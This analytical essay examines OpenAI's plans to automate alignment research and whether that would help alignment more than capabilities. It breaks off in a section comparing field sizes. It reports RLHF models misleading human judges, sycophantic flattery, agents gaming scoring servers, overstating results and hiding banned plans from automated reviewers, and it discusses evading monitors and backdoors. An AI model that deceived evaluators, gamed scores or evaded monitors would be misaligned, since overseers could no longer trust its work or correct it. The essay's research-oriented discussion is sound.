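# OpenAI's case for automating alignment research, and whether it helps alignment more than capabilities

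## What OpenAI proposed in 2022 and 2023

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published two plans for keeping future AI systems under human control, in August 2022 and July 2023. Both centred on building an AI system that could do safety research about as well as a human expert, then having it do most of the research still needed to make more powerful systems safe. Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment team, was first author of both plans. In a podcast interview, Daniel Filan's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), he admitted that it is "somewhat crazy" to use AI to solve a problem that building AI creates, but he thought it was the best plan available.

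Alignment research is work on making AI systems do what people intend and hold acceptable values. Capabilities research is work on making AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. Day-to-day work in the two fields is similar, since researchers in both write training code, run experiments and read plots, so a tool that speeds up one will tend to speed up the other. Capabilities spillover is the speed-up of capabilities research that comes from work or tools meant for alignment. An automated alignment researcher, an AI system that does the tasks of a human alignment researcher at roughly human level, would be an extreme case of such a tool. With enough spillover, OpenAI's plan to automate alignment research would speed up the arrival of the systems it aims to make safe.

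### Learning from human feedback, and where it stops working

Both plans start from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn GPT-3, which continued whatever text it received, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. They hired 40 contractors to write examples of good answers, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those examples. The contractors then ranked different outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train a separate network, the reward model, to predict which output a person would prefer. The language model then produced answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to score higher. People preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter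 InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters. An alignment method had also made a much better product, which is one reason it is hard to separate alignment research from capabilities research.

The reward model learns what people approve of, which is a good stand-in for quality only while people can tell good work from bad. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when they cannot. Judges had three minutes to check an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to check a program. After RLHF, their approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the set-up, while correctness barely changed. In one set-up, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The models had learned to invent supporting evidence and to write faulty programs that still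 passed the judges' own simple tests. The models were small and the judges were rushed, and in the programming experiment the researchers based the reward on the two easiest tests for each problem, to imitate how people check code. A patient expert would have caught more errors, but a time limit is a reasonable substitute for the gap in ability that OpenAI expected to face.

The arithmetic behind one such failure is fairly simple. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false belief. In their idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β measures how hard the training pushes, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If p is the rate of agreement before training, then for small β that rate changes by about

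β × p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting the user).

If raters' preferences make the reward for agreement even slightly higher, a little training makes the model agree more often. The effect disappears only where the model was already almost certain to respond one way.

OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, as it explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). An update to the model behind ChatGPT added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the model began flattering people and validating their anger. Although flattery is not hard for a person to recognise, the company's tests looked good and trial users liked the update. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and withdrew it within days.

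### The August 2022 post

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, sets out three "pillars", with RLHF as the base. The post describes InstructGPT as still far from fully aligned. Leike, Schulman and Wu did not expect RLHF to be enough to align artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work, but they wanted to use it as a component of a better approach.

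The next pillar is training AI to help people judge AI work that is too hard for them to judge alone, an approach generally called scalable oversight. OpenAI favoured a version called recursive reward modelling. Developers first train an assistant to judge some kind of work, which is a comparatively easy job. A person and the assistant then supervise a model on a harder job, and that model can help judge something harder still. The simplest assistant is a critic that points out flaws. OpenAI reported that people given such critiques found 50% more flaws in summaries. Leike was pleased with the result, but he noted in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), on his personal blog, that the task was not hard for people and the model was not superhuman. The result is therefore weak evidence about the cases that worried OpenAI.

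The remaining pillar, training AI systems to do alignment research, is what makes the plan distinctive. Leike, Schulman and Wu knew of no alignment solution that would keep working however capable AI became, and thought it would be very hard to find one. They proposed building and aligning a system that could make faster and better progress on alignment than people can. Human researchers would move from producing research to reviewing it, and would eventually hand over almost all the mental labour.

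They had several reasons for thinking this feasible:

- Evaluating alignment research is "substantially easier than producing it", above all with AI help. OpenAI offered no evidence for this in the post, although the whole scheme leans on it; Leike argued for it at length on his blog.
- The system can be "narrower" than AGI. It needs human-level ability only in the relevant fields, and the authors expected such a system to be easier to align than a general one.
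- Language models arrive with a great deal of knowledge about human values, and "out of the box" they are not agents pursuing goals of their own.
- Much alignment research consists of text or code, and a system can do it without unrestricted internet access.

OpenAI took comfort in 2022 from the passivity of language models, and of its claims this one has held up least well. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike, by then working at the rival company Anthropic, wrote that reinforcement learning had since become a much bigger part of training, and that early models with a lot of it cheated on tests and deceived people in evaluations. He also reported that developers had brought much of this under control, but OpenAI's original reason for comfort no longer holds.

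The goal came from Leike's blog, where earlier in 2022 he had proposed a "minimal viable product" for alignment, borrowing the start-up term for the simplest version of a product that is still worth having. He reasoned that people may never be able to solve the whole alignment problem unaided, so they should aim for a system just good enough to make more progress than they can, and let it help with the rest. In December he explained how much easier this goal is to meet. The system need not be fully aligned, as long as people discard any of its work they cannot rigorously check. It needs no long-term goals or lasting memory. It can also be slower and more expensive than a less aligned system, because the two do not have to compete in a market.

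### The Superalignment plan of July 2023

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) raised the target from AGI to superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, which the company thought could arrive within the decade. Leike wrote it with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, and the two were to lead a new team. The team would build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast computing power, and use it to align superintelligence step by step. Leike told Filan that he pictured the AI taking over work one type of task at a time rather than one employee at a time. He wanted 99% or 99.9% of tasks automated, because people doing the remaining 1% could then support a hundred times the output.

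The plan for aligning this researcher begins with a scalable training method, which combines scalable oversight with work on generalisation. People can supervise a model only on problems they understand, so the team wanted to learn how the model's behaviour carries over to problems people don't understand. Leike had at least softened his view of generalisation. In December 2022 he had warned that relying on it amounts to "flying blind", but by July 2023 he was asking whether researchers could come to understand it well enough to use it.

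The next step is validation, which means checking whether the trained model is aligned. OpenAI proposed automating the search for bad behaviour and for bad "internals", the latter by having AI work out what the parts of a network compute (automated interpretability). In the interview, Leike set the important condition that developers must not train the model on these checks, since a model trained on a test may learn only to pass it.

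The last step is a stress test, in which the team would deliberately train misaligned models and confirm that its methods catch the worst kinds. Leike stressed that the goals in such a test should be harmless, such as getting a person to say a certain catchphrase. Researchers would then see how much help a model needs before it can lie consistently enough to pass. The test is worth trying, but a model trained to lie may differ from one that learns to mislead by accident. Wen and colleagues found that a detection method that was almost perfect at spotting a deliberately planted flaw did no better than chance on the misleading answers that ordinary RLHF had produced.

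OpenAI gave itself four years, until mid-2027, to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment". Building the automated researcher was an intermediate goal, which Leike wanted mostly finished after three years.

OpenAI worded its pledge of computing power in two ways in the announcement. The opening lines promise "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, OpenAI dedicates "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment. Both refer to a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not a fifth of whatever it might buy later. Leike told Filan that this included chips already on order. OpenAI gave no yearly schedule, and it left open how much would go to the new team, since it expected "many teams" to contribute. Fortune (2024), citing people familiar with the team's work, reported that nobody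 ever settled how to count the 20% and that the team never received anything close to it.

### The limitations OpenAI listed

The 2022 post ends with five limitations. One is that the plan gives too little weight to robustness and interpretability, in which OpenAI admitted it was underinvesting. The 2023 plan made both part of validation. Another limitation is that using AI to help with evaluation can amplify subtle biases or weaknesses in the assistant. Later experience partly supports this concern. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes in reviewing earlier work that critic models can report problems that do not exist. According to *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), OpenAI's critic model CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it could not outperform CriticGPT alone. If people add so little, they are unlikely to keep the critic's errors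 out of the training signal.

OpenAI also warned that AI development might change abruptly, so that lessons from models like InstructGPT would no longer apply. It added that the hardest parts of alignment might be unrelated to the training signal, though it thought a good signal would still be necessary. For example, a model might learn a goal that fits its training perfectly but differs from what people wanted in new situations.

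The remaining limitation could defeat the whole plan. OpenAI conceded that even the weakest AI system able to contribute to the research "might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned", and that if so, it would not get much help from such systems.

Suppose AI becomes useful for alignment research at capability level U, and a misaligned system becomes able to cause a catastrophe at level D. If U is below D, people can use an imperfectly aligned assistant, discard any work they cannot verify, and survive its misbehaviour. If U is above D, they must align the assistant properly before they use it, with methods they found without its help. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* calls this a chicken-and-egg problem. The plan might still help in that case, provided a system at level U is much easier to align than a superintelligence, but the first attempt would have to succeed.

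There are decent reasons to fear that AI systems will become dangerous before they are capable enough to do useful alignment research. Filan told Leike that a good alignment researcher has to be creative, plan towards a goal, and understand very well how AI systems go wrong, and that a dangerous system would have the same skills. Leike answered that nobody can know in advance in which order skills will appear, and that developers should measure it. They can test how well a model lies, or how well it could copy itself out of the company's computers, and compare that with how much it helps with alignment research. He added that the research divides into small tasks that don't require long-term goals, such as suggesting the next experiment after a paper.

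Filan objected that choosing the next experiment well requires having the whole project in mind. Leike agreed, but thought developers could supply that context in the prompt and have a person judge whether the proposed direction looks good, without training the model on how the project turns out years later. This seems right, but it makes the arrangement's safety depend on people recognising good research directions, so the answer to the danger problem relies on the claim that checking is easy.

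Leike's other answers are more limited than they first appear. In his December 2022 post, he reasonably cited a theorem-proving program as an example of a safe and clearly useful system, but such a program helps only with research that people can state as formal mathematics. He also suggested denying the system internet access and the ability to run arbitrary code. But in the same post he described most alignment work as ordinary machine learning, which involves writing code and training models, and a system that cannot run code will not automate 99% of that work. He also acknowledged that people would use the system's research to build its successors, which gives a misaligned system a way to gain power.

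By January 2026, Leike had reported that Anthropic's model Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code and running many standard experiments, without catastrophe. For assistance of that kind, U appears to lie below D. Leike also reported little progress on hard "fuzzy" tasks, where experts may disagree about whether an attempt succeeded, unlike "crisp" tasks, which have a clear test of success. A fully automated researcher would have to decide what research is worth doing, which is a fuzzy task. He hoped that people could work around this gap, for example by letting models try many ideas and filtering the results.

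Footnote B of the 2023 announcement lists assumptions that might fail besides people's ability to supervise. Models might generalise badly once in use, or might learn to detect and undermine supervision during training. The second possibility would damage every step of the plan, since a model that recognises a test can behave well during the test. Under footnote C, OpenAI would count the problem as solved only once it had also persuaded other researchers in machine learning and AI safety that it had succeeded. If OpenAI could not reach very high confidence, it hoped its findings would at least help others to plan.

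These limitations don't include spillover. OpenAI doesn't claim in either document that alignment research is easier to automate than capabilities research, or that alignment would gain more from automation. The comparisons it makes are between checking research and producing it, and between narrow systems and general ones. Leike argues in his personal blog and interviews that alignment could benefit more than capabilities. He told Filan, for instance, that an equal boost to both fields would help alignment more because its community is smaller.

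## Whether people can check alignment research done by AI

OpenAI's plan turns human researchers into reviewers of AI's work, so reviewing has to take much less time and skill than doing the research. Leike defended this assumption in December 2022, in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, with the principle that "evaluation is easier than generation". On Filan's podcast, AXRP, he said that reading a paper and recognising a good idea is much easier than producing the paper, though he never said that evaluation is easy.

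### Why checking might be easier

Leike argues, mostly by example, that checking work is easier than doing it. Most computer scientists believe there is a large class of problems whose solutions are quick to check but slow to find. Football fans can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and buyers can compare phones they could not build. He also argues that people need this principle even without AI. If alignment research were as hard to check as to do, someone who solved alignment could not convince anyone else, and every developer would have to solve it again.

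Leike accepted that there are exceptions. One of them, food supplements, seems more like alignment than phones do. Buyers need laboratory equipment to tell whether a supplement works, so the market is full of poor ones. A phone's owner soon notices a bad battery, but a developer who uses a flawed alignment method may see only good behaviour until the system has both a reason and an opportunity to behave differently.

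The computer science example also applies to only part of alignment research. A completed sudoku is quick to check because the reader can test it directly. But alignment researchers often want to know that a system will never do something, such as deceive its developers. No single test can confirm that, although one counterexample can refute it. The principle therefore applies much better to a critic looking for a flaw than to a reviewer who has to certify that there are none.

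### What the NeurIPS experiment measured

Leike's main numerical evidence came from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. He estimated that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review (four reviews of three hours each). Yet separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject, and on 94% for the papers chosen for talks, which he called "an incredibly high agreement rate".

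The figures come from an experiment that the conference's organisers ran in 2021. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), in *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, describe how they sent 882 papers to two committees that did not know about each other. The committees disagreed on 203 papers, so 77% is correct. But they also rejected most papers, and two committees that do so will often agree by luck. If each accepts a share p of papers at random, they agree with probability

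p² + (1 − p)².

At an acceptance rate of 25% this gives about 62%. The actual rate in the experiment was 22.7%, which gives 65%.

| | The two committees | Random choice at the same rates |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on accept or reject | 77% | 65% |
| Papers that both accepted | 99 | about 46 |
| Agreement on which papers deserved a talk | about 94.6% | about 94.1% |
| Papers that both chose for a talk | 3 | about 1 |

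The 94% agreement is nearly worthless as evidence because almost all of it consists of papers that neither committee chose for talks. One committee picked 29 papers and the other picked 25, with three in common. Overall, the reviewers' agreement was about a third of the way from chance to perfect, and 50.6% of the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other.

Leike thought 77% compared well with the 70–80% agreement among the contractors who judged OpenAI's model outputs, but the contractors' agreement was probably stronger. Two people choosing the better of two answers agree half the time by chance, so 75% agreement on that task is halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

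His more modest point still holds. He asked whether agreement no better than chance would have counted against automating alignment research, and the reviewers agreed more often than they would have by chance, with about 1% of the authors' effort. 2021 was not an unusual year, either. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, estimated from public review scores that two committees at another conference, ICLR, would have disagreed on 20–25% of papers between 2017 and 2025.

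Some of the disagreement is also harmless. In 48% of their answers to the NeurIPS organisers, the people who had overseen the split decisions said the paper was borderline. But in other cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed. Such errors are more worrying for alignment, where an unnoticed flaw might end up in the training of a powerful system. The experiment can't show how many flaws both committees missed, because it measured agreement and had no independent record of which papers were right.

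### Deceptive work, and code that nobody can safely run

NeurIPS authors mostly want their results to be correct, but a misaligned AI doing research might not. Leike acknowledged that work designed to deceive may be much harder to check. For example, someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how the model behaves. A reviewer who has never heard of this trick would approve the training code.

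His other caveat was about code. Reviewers normally run a program to see what it does, but they can't do so safely if the program might break out of its test environment. They would have to read it first, and Leike admitted that it "could be easier to rewrite the code from scratch" than to find a hidden flaw. By August 2023 he was more cautious about ordinary research too. He told 80,000 Hours, another podcast, that people aren't very good at evaluating research without a lot of time, and that some fake research had escaped notice for decades.

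Leike proposed giving reviewers AI help and measuring how much it helps. Researchers can insert a flaw into a piece of work and see whether an assisted reviewer finds it. They can also train one copy of the model to tell flawed work from sound work, and ask another copy to write a critique. If the trained copy detects flaws that the critique leaves out, the model has information that is not reaching the reviewer. OpenAI found the gap between the flaws detected and those critiqued surprisingly small, although it did not shrink as models grew.

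Filan worried that the process might instead produce critiques that merely sound good to people, which would then train the next critic to do the same. Leike agreed the concern was valid and wanted to test it. Planted flaws help with this because the experimenter knows where they are, but they are limited to flaws that a person or model thought to plant.

### Picking good ideas out of a large pile

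Even a good reviewer struggles when good ideas are rare. In January 2026 Leike suggested letting models try many things and filtering the results, so suppose that they produce a million ideas, of which one in 1,000 is good. A reviewer accepts 90% of the good ideas and 5% of the bad ones. That makes 900 good ideas accepted, along with 49,950 bad ones:

900 / (900 + 49,950) ≈ 1.8%.

This reviewer is much better than the NeurIPS committees appear to be, and still more than 98% of the accepted ideas are bad.

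Further reviews could fix this if the reviewers' mistakes were independent. After a second reviewer with the same error rates, about a quarter of the surviving ideas would be good, and after a third, about 85%. But if one bad idea in a hundred got past every reviewer, with the overall error rate still at 5%, no number of reviews would raise the share of good ideas above 7%. A million reviews at 12 hours each would take about 6,000 working years, so AI would have to do most of the filtering. The models used would probably be similar to the ones that produced the ideas, which would make it hard to get independent mistakes.

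Taking only the highest-rated idea works better than accepting every idea rated above a threshold. If the ratings contain ordinary bell-curve noise, with the same 90% and 5% rates, the top-rated idea of the million is almost certainly good. There are a thousand good ideas, and the one that gains most from the noise will nearly always outscore every bad one. So Leike's hope is reasonable where bad ideas get high ratings only by luck. It fails if some bad ideas are especially persuasive, because those will get the top ratings, and training a model on reviewers' approval tends to produce persuasive ideas.

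### Replacing judgement with a score

Researchers can avoid much of this problem if they have a reliable score. In his January 2026 post, *Alignment is not solved*, Leike called automated alignment research "a hard fuzzy task" but said that progress on fuzzy tasks was not necessarily critical to achieving it. He argued that researchers had already found ways to measure progress in several areas. They could measure how aligned a production model is by having one AI system try to provoke bad behaviour and another judge the result. In other areas they could write a marking scheme, let the automated researchers optimise against it, and revise it until it was hard to cheat.

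He also expected people to be able to follow the work of a human-level automated researcher, because alignment research is their own field. Decisions that rest on taste took up "only a very small fraction" of his team's research time, and he thought the automated researcher was "in sight". But the time a decision takes is a poor measure of its importance. Choosing a research question may take an afternoon and determine whether the next six months of experiments are useful.

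Anthropic tested the measurable part of this programme in April 2026. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, with Leike among the authors, gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents a problem called weak-to-strong supervision: how to train a strong model using only the imperfect labels of a weaker one. In Anthropic's explanation, the weak model stands in for people and the strong one for a future system much smarter than they are. The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

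PGR = (trained strong model − weak teacher) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak teacher).

A PGR of 0 means that the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 means that it did as well as if it had learned from correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods to predict which chatbot answer people prefer, and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents proposed their own ideas, ran experiments and shared findings on a forum. They reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

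The researchers then tried two of the agents' methods on maths and coding tasks. The best one worked on both, while the other worked on maths but failed on code. They also took a method that had scored 0.78 and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model. It gained half a point, which is within the noise. They suspected that their way of extracting the model's preferences was at fault, but there is no evidence yet that the result carries over to production training.

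The agents also found ways to game the score. They could submit answers to the scoring server as often as they liked, so they changed one answer at a time and used the change in score to work out the correct label. They also picked random seeds that happened to score well. On the coding task, they ran the programs to see which worked, bypassing the weak teacher they were supposed to learn from. The researchers had worked hard to make the tasks resistant to cheating, but none of them predicted these tricks. The 0.97 comes from data that the agents could query without limit, so the transfer to maths and code is better evidence that they made real progress.

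Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent coming up with them. This directly supports Leike's principle, but it is only their impression, since they give no timings. They also expect agents to eventually produce ideas that are harder to verify if training rewards only results.

### A wider test in August 2026

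In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) extended the approach to ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). For each problem, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for training methods that improved a small open model on several public tests. The researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general ability. Drawing on the April experiment, they also kept one test for each problem entirely hidden from the agents.

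The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden test for all ten problems, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers also compared the agents with 28 people who had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they covered seven of the ten problems. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

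The comparison favored the agents. They mostly worked by seeing how their ideas performed and revising them, which the people could not do. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so luck inflates it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. Perhaps more informative is that agents did no better when they started from one of the human ideas. For problems with good tests, current agents may not need an expert to suggest a direction.

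A monitoring system found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), which the researchers excluded. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance, but in eight it tried to disguise a banned plan from the automated reviewer. The true rate could be higher, because the system that confirmed the cheating was also Claude Opus 4.8. It relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, which helps only if that reasoning reflects what they are doing. Chen and colleagues note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

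They also ran an early study on a production-grade model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an unfinished version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, and brought that version's score on an automated behavioural audit to 65%, against 72% for the released model. This is more encouraging than the April attempt, but Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit used for the final score, and the audit covered only the ten chosen problems.

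### Errors that nobody notices

Both experiments gave the agents a number to improve. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, argue that automation could go badly wrong in alignment research without such a measure. They use Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks, and add that some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise even without a clear test of success. For example, people can recognise a picture of a bus even though nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture show one. The dangerous tasks are those where human judgement is systematically wrong.

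They expect alignment research to contain more fuzzy tasks than capabilities research. Capabilities researchers can train a model, run it on a benchmark and adjust the training. Alignment researchers want to know whether a powerful system would do something terrible if it could. They can't safely give it the chance, so they have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply. Someone also has to combine this evidence to estimate whether the next system is safe.

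Reviewers can miss errors even if no AI is trying to sabotage the work. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. AI systems may also make mistakes that a human reviewer would not think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give one example in which an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which lets the model being tested know that it is in a test. In most sciences, later work exposes such errors, but in alignment research the correction might come only after a developer has released a dangerous system.

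Combining the evidence is hard even when each study is sound. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues a goal of its own. It passes ten tests, each of which an honest model always passes and a scheming model passes half the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten tests share a flaw that lets any scheming model pass, it falls only to about 9%. Reviewers who checked each test separately might find nothing wrong and still underestimate the chance of scheming by a factor of about 90.

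Bowkis and colleagues admit that human research has these weaknesses too. They give plausible reasons to expect AI research to be worse but don't estimate how much worse, and people caught most of the errors they cite from current models. Their argument limits how far the April and August results support OpenAI's plan, but it doesn't undermine the results themselves, which Chen and colleagues claim only for problems that public tests or automated audits can measure. The agents searched for training methods, a task with a crisp score, while people chose the problems and the tests, worked out which high scores came from cheating, and decided what the results meant for real systems. The people's tasks were the fuzzy ones, and an automated researcher doing 99% of the work would have to take over most of them.

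Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment that would address the question more directly. One team would have an AI agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another would try to find them with AI help. The share of errors the second team missed would replace the 5% assumed in the example of the million ideas, at least for the kinds of error the first team could think of.

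## Whether alignment gains more than capabilities

When Leike proposed the minimal viable product for alignment in March 2022, he wrote that a system with a similar design might speed up AI progress more than alignment progress. He gave four replies to this objection that December in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, and added more arguments when he spoke to Filan in July 2023.

How much alignment needs to gain depends on how far behind it starts. Suppose, for illustration, that at today's pace researchers would take 20 years to solve alignment and 10 to build dangerously capable AI. If AI makes both fields ten times faster, solving alignment would take two years and building the dangerous AI would take one, so the solution would still come too late. To finish first, alignment research would have to speed up more than twice as much as capabilities research.

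If alignment needed only five years, speeding up both fields equally would normally leave it ahead. But *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* (2023), a critique on the forum LessWrong, cites the alignment researcher Nate Soares's point that some necessary parts of the work may be very hard to speed up. If one of the five years can't be shortened, alignment still takes 1.4 years after a tenfold speed-up (0.4 years for the other four, plus the slow year), and capabilities research finishes first.

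### RLHF as an example of spillover

RLHF is the clearest case of an alignment method that also helped capabilities. Leike counted InstructGPT's gain over GPT-3 as good news for alignment, especially since it took only about 50,000 human comparisons and 300,000 training episodes. But a company with no interest in alignment would also have wanted that improvement from so little feedback and training.

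In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote that the company's progress on alignment had been "very intertwined" with general AI progress. One of his examples was RLHF, an alignment method he called key to training early AI assistants. The other was chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts for signs of misbehaviour. In that case general progress helped alignment, because the method depended on advances in models that reason in writing.

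Pachocki reports that later advances are also making this kind of monitoring less reliable for OpenAI, partly because newer models can do more without writing down their reasoning and partly because they are getting better at manipulating what they write. He warns that alignment progress may not "sufficiently outstrip" progress in general intelligence.

Alignment and capabilities research share ideas, so whether spillover is harmful overall depends on which field can make more use of them. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* argues that it will usually be capabilities, because an unaligned system is far easier to build than an aligned one. RLHF seems to fit this argument so far. It improved products immediately, but OpenAI never expected it to be enough to align AGI.

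### Automation that will happen anyway

Leike's simplest reply was that people will automate machine learning research whatever the alignment team does. He found it "incredibly hard to believe" that researchers wouldn't think of it as soon as it became feasible. He had already argued in March 2022 that if the timing of this automation depends on what models can do, his project wouldn't change the overall rate of AI progress.

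He was right about what researchers would do. In September 2026 OpenAI published an account of how it uses AI to speed up its own research (Kahn, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, 2026). There is also some experimental evidence of the speed-up from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Its pilot, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Anyone who trains models can use a faster fine-tuning script, whether they work on alignment or capabilities.

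*Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* summarises Leike's reply as "that's going to happen anyway so it's fine", and complains that he never explains why it's fine. The complaint is fair, because if automation is coming regardless, the alignment team does little extra harm by working on it, but alignment could still fall behind capabilities.

The word "anyway" also obscures the fact that OpenAI has a choice. Pachocki writes that OpenAI focuses its research on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors, because it believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. He adds that he doesn't mean to endorse a great acceleration as the right course for the research community. OpenAI could have chosen differently, at least at the margin. He believes it could make its models better at mathematics research, but it prioritizes self-improvement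 and automated alignment research. An individual alignment researcher can reasonably treat automation as inevitable, but the argument is much less convincing from a company that is helping to make it happen, because bringing automation forward by a year would leave alignment researchers with one less year to prepare.

### Two kinds of research work

Leike gave Filan a more useful version of the argument, which sorted the tasks in alignment research into two groups. One group is ordinary machine learning work, such as implementing and running experiments and looking at the results, which he expected the wider field to automate. The other is questions specific to alignment, such as which experiments would improve scalable oversight or how to make progress in interpretability. His team's job was to automate the work on these questions.

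If Leike's team failed at this, automation would probably leave alignment further behind. Suppose that AI does a share *a* of a field's work in almost no time, and that the rest takes as long as before. The field then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − a).

For example, if ordinary machine learning makes up 90% of capabilities work and 60% of alignment work, automating only that part would make capabilities research 10 times faster and alignment research 2.5 times faster. For alignment to match the capabilities speedup, AI would also have to do three quarters of the alignment-specific work, reducing the share left for people from 40% to 10%. But the same AI might also be good at choosing capabilities experiments. If it did three quarters of the remaining capabilities work too, capabilities research would be 40 times faster, and alignment would again be behind by a factor of four.

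The 90% and 60% are invented, and real figures would be useful. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, begins to provide them for capabilities research. It divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. A similar list for alignment research would show how much of the work falls outside ordinary machine learning.

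Leike's case for alignment therefore needs tasks that help alignment much more than capabilities. In December 2022 he suggested there are plenty, because alignment is a young field that still has to sort out its basic concepts and formal tools. He also thought that choosing better projects could make his team much more effective even if AI automated none of the engineering. This part of the work would favour alignment most, but he admitted that it is also the part he would "least like to entrust" to a model whose alignment was in doubt.

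The critics doubt, to different degrees, that such a specialised tool is possible. *My thoughts on OpenAI's alignment plan* (2022), another LessWrong post, accepts that alignment may need a different type of thinking, so a system might be better at it than at capabilities research, but argues that alignment is probably harder to automate. Capabilities research has clearer benchmarks and results that are easier to verify, and it brings in money that pays for more computing power. AI might also be best at running many experiments quickly, which would suit capabilities research better than conceptual work.

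*Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* is more pessimistic, calling it highly unlikely that anyone will build an assistant that helps alignment research but not AI research in general. A company could still build a general research assistant and use it only for alignment, but that would take strong security and a lot of discipline. The post asks OpenAI to say openly if this is its plan.

### Why the agents' results don't settle it

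By late 2026, AI agents had been tested on both alignment and capabilities research, but the scores aren't directly comparable. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked agents to invent a new training method that matched the gains from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents had no prior exposure to the paper on that technique. Despite spending thousands of dollars on experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task, and they had prior knowledge of the human method.

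In Anthropic's experiments, by contrast, agents did better than human researchers on several alignment problems. It would be easy to conclude that alignment research is the easier of the two to automate, but the human baselines were very different. Epoch AI compared its agents with a successful published invention, while the people in Anthropic's April experiment had only tuned existing methods, reaching a PGR of 0.23 against the agents' 0.97. If Anthropic had scored its agents in Epoch AI's way, as a share of the human gain, they would have got

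0.97 / 0.23 ≈ 420%.

If the human researchers had instead found a method with a PGR of 0.9, the same agents would have scored about 108%. The experiments also used different models and kinds of task. Anthropic's agents looked for any way to raise the score on a given alignment problem, while Epoch AI wanted a training method to rival one particular invention. A useful comparison would give the same agents matched problems from each field, with equal budgets and equally strong human baselines.

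Agents do worse in general when there is no simple test of success. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) reports two case studies on unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results. Capabilities research also requires judgement where success is hard to test. But if Bowkis and colleagues are right that alignment has more fuzzy tasks, agents' weakness at these tasks will hold alignment back more.

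### The smaller field

Leike claims that an equal boost would help alignment more than capabilities because the alignment community is smaller. That claim depends on what "equal" means. In an example that again uses illustrative numbers, a company has 25 alignment researchers and 500 capabilities researchers, and each AI worker counts as one person.

| What changes | Alignment workers | Capabilities workers | Ratio |
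|---|---|---|---|
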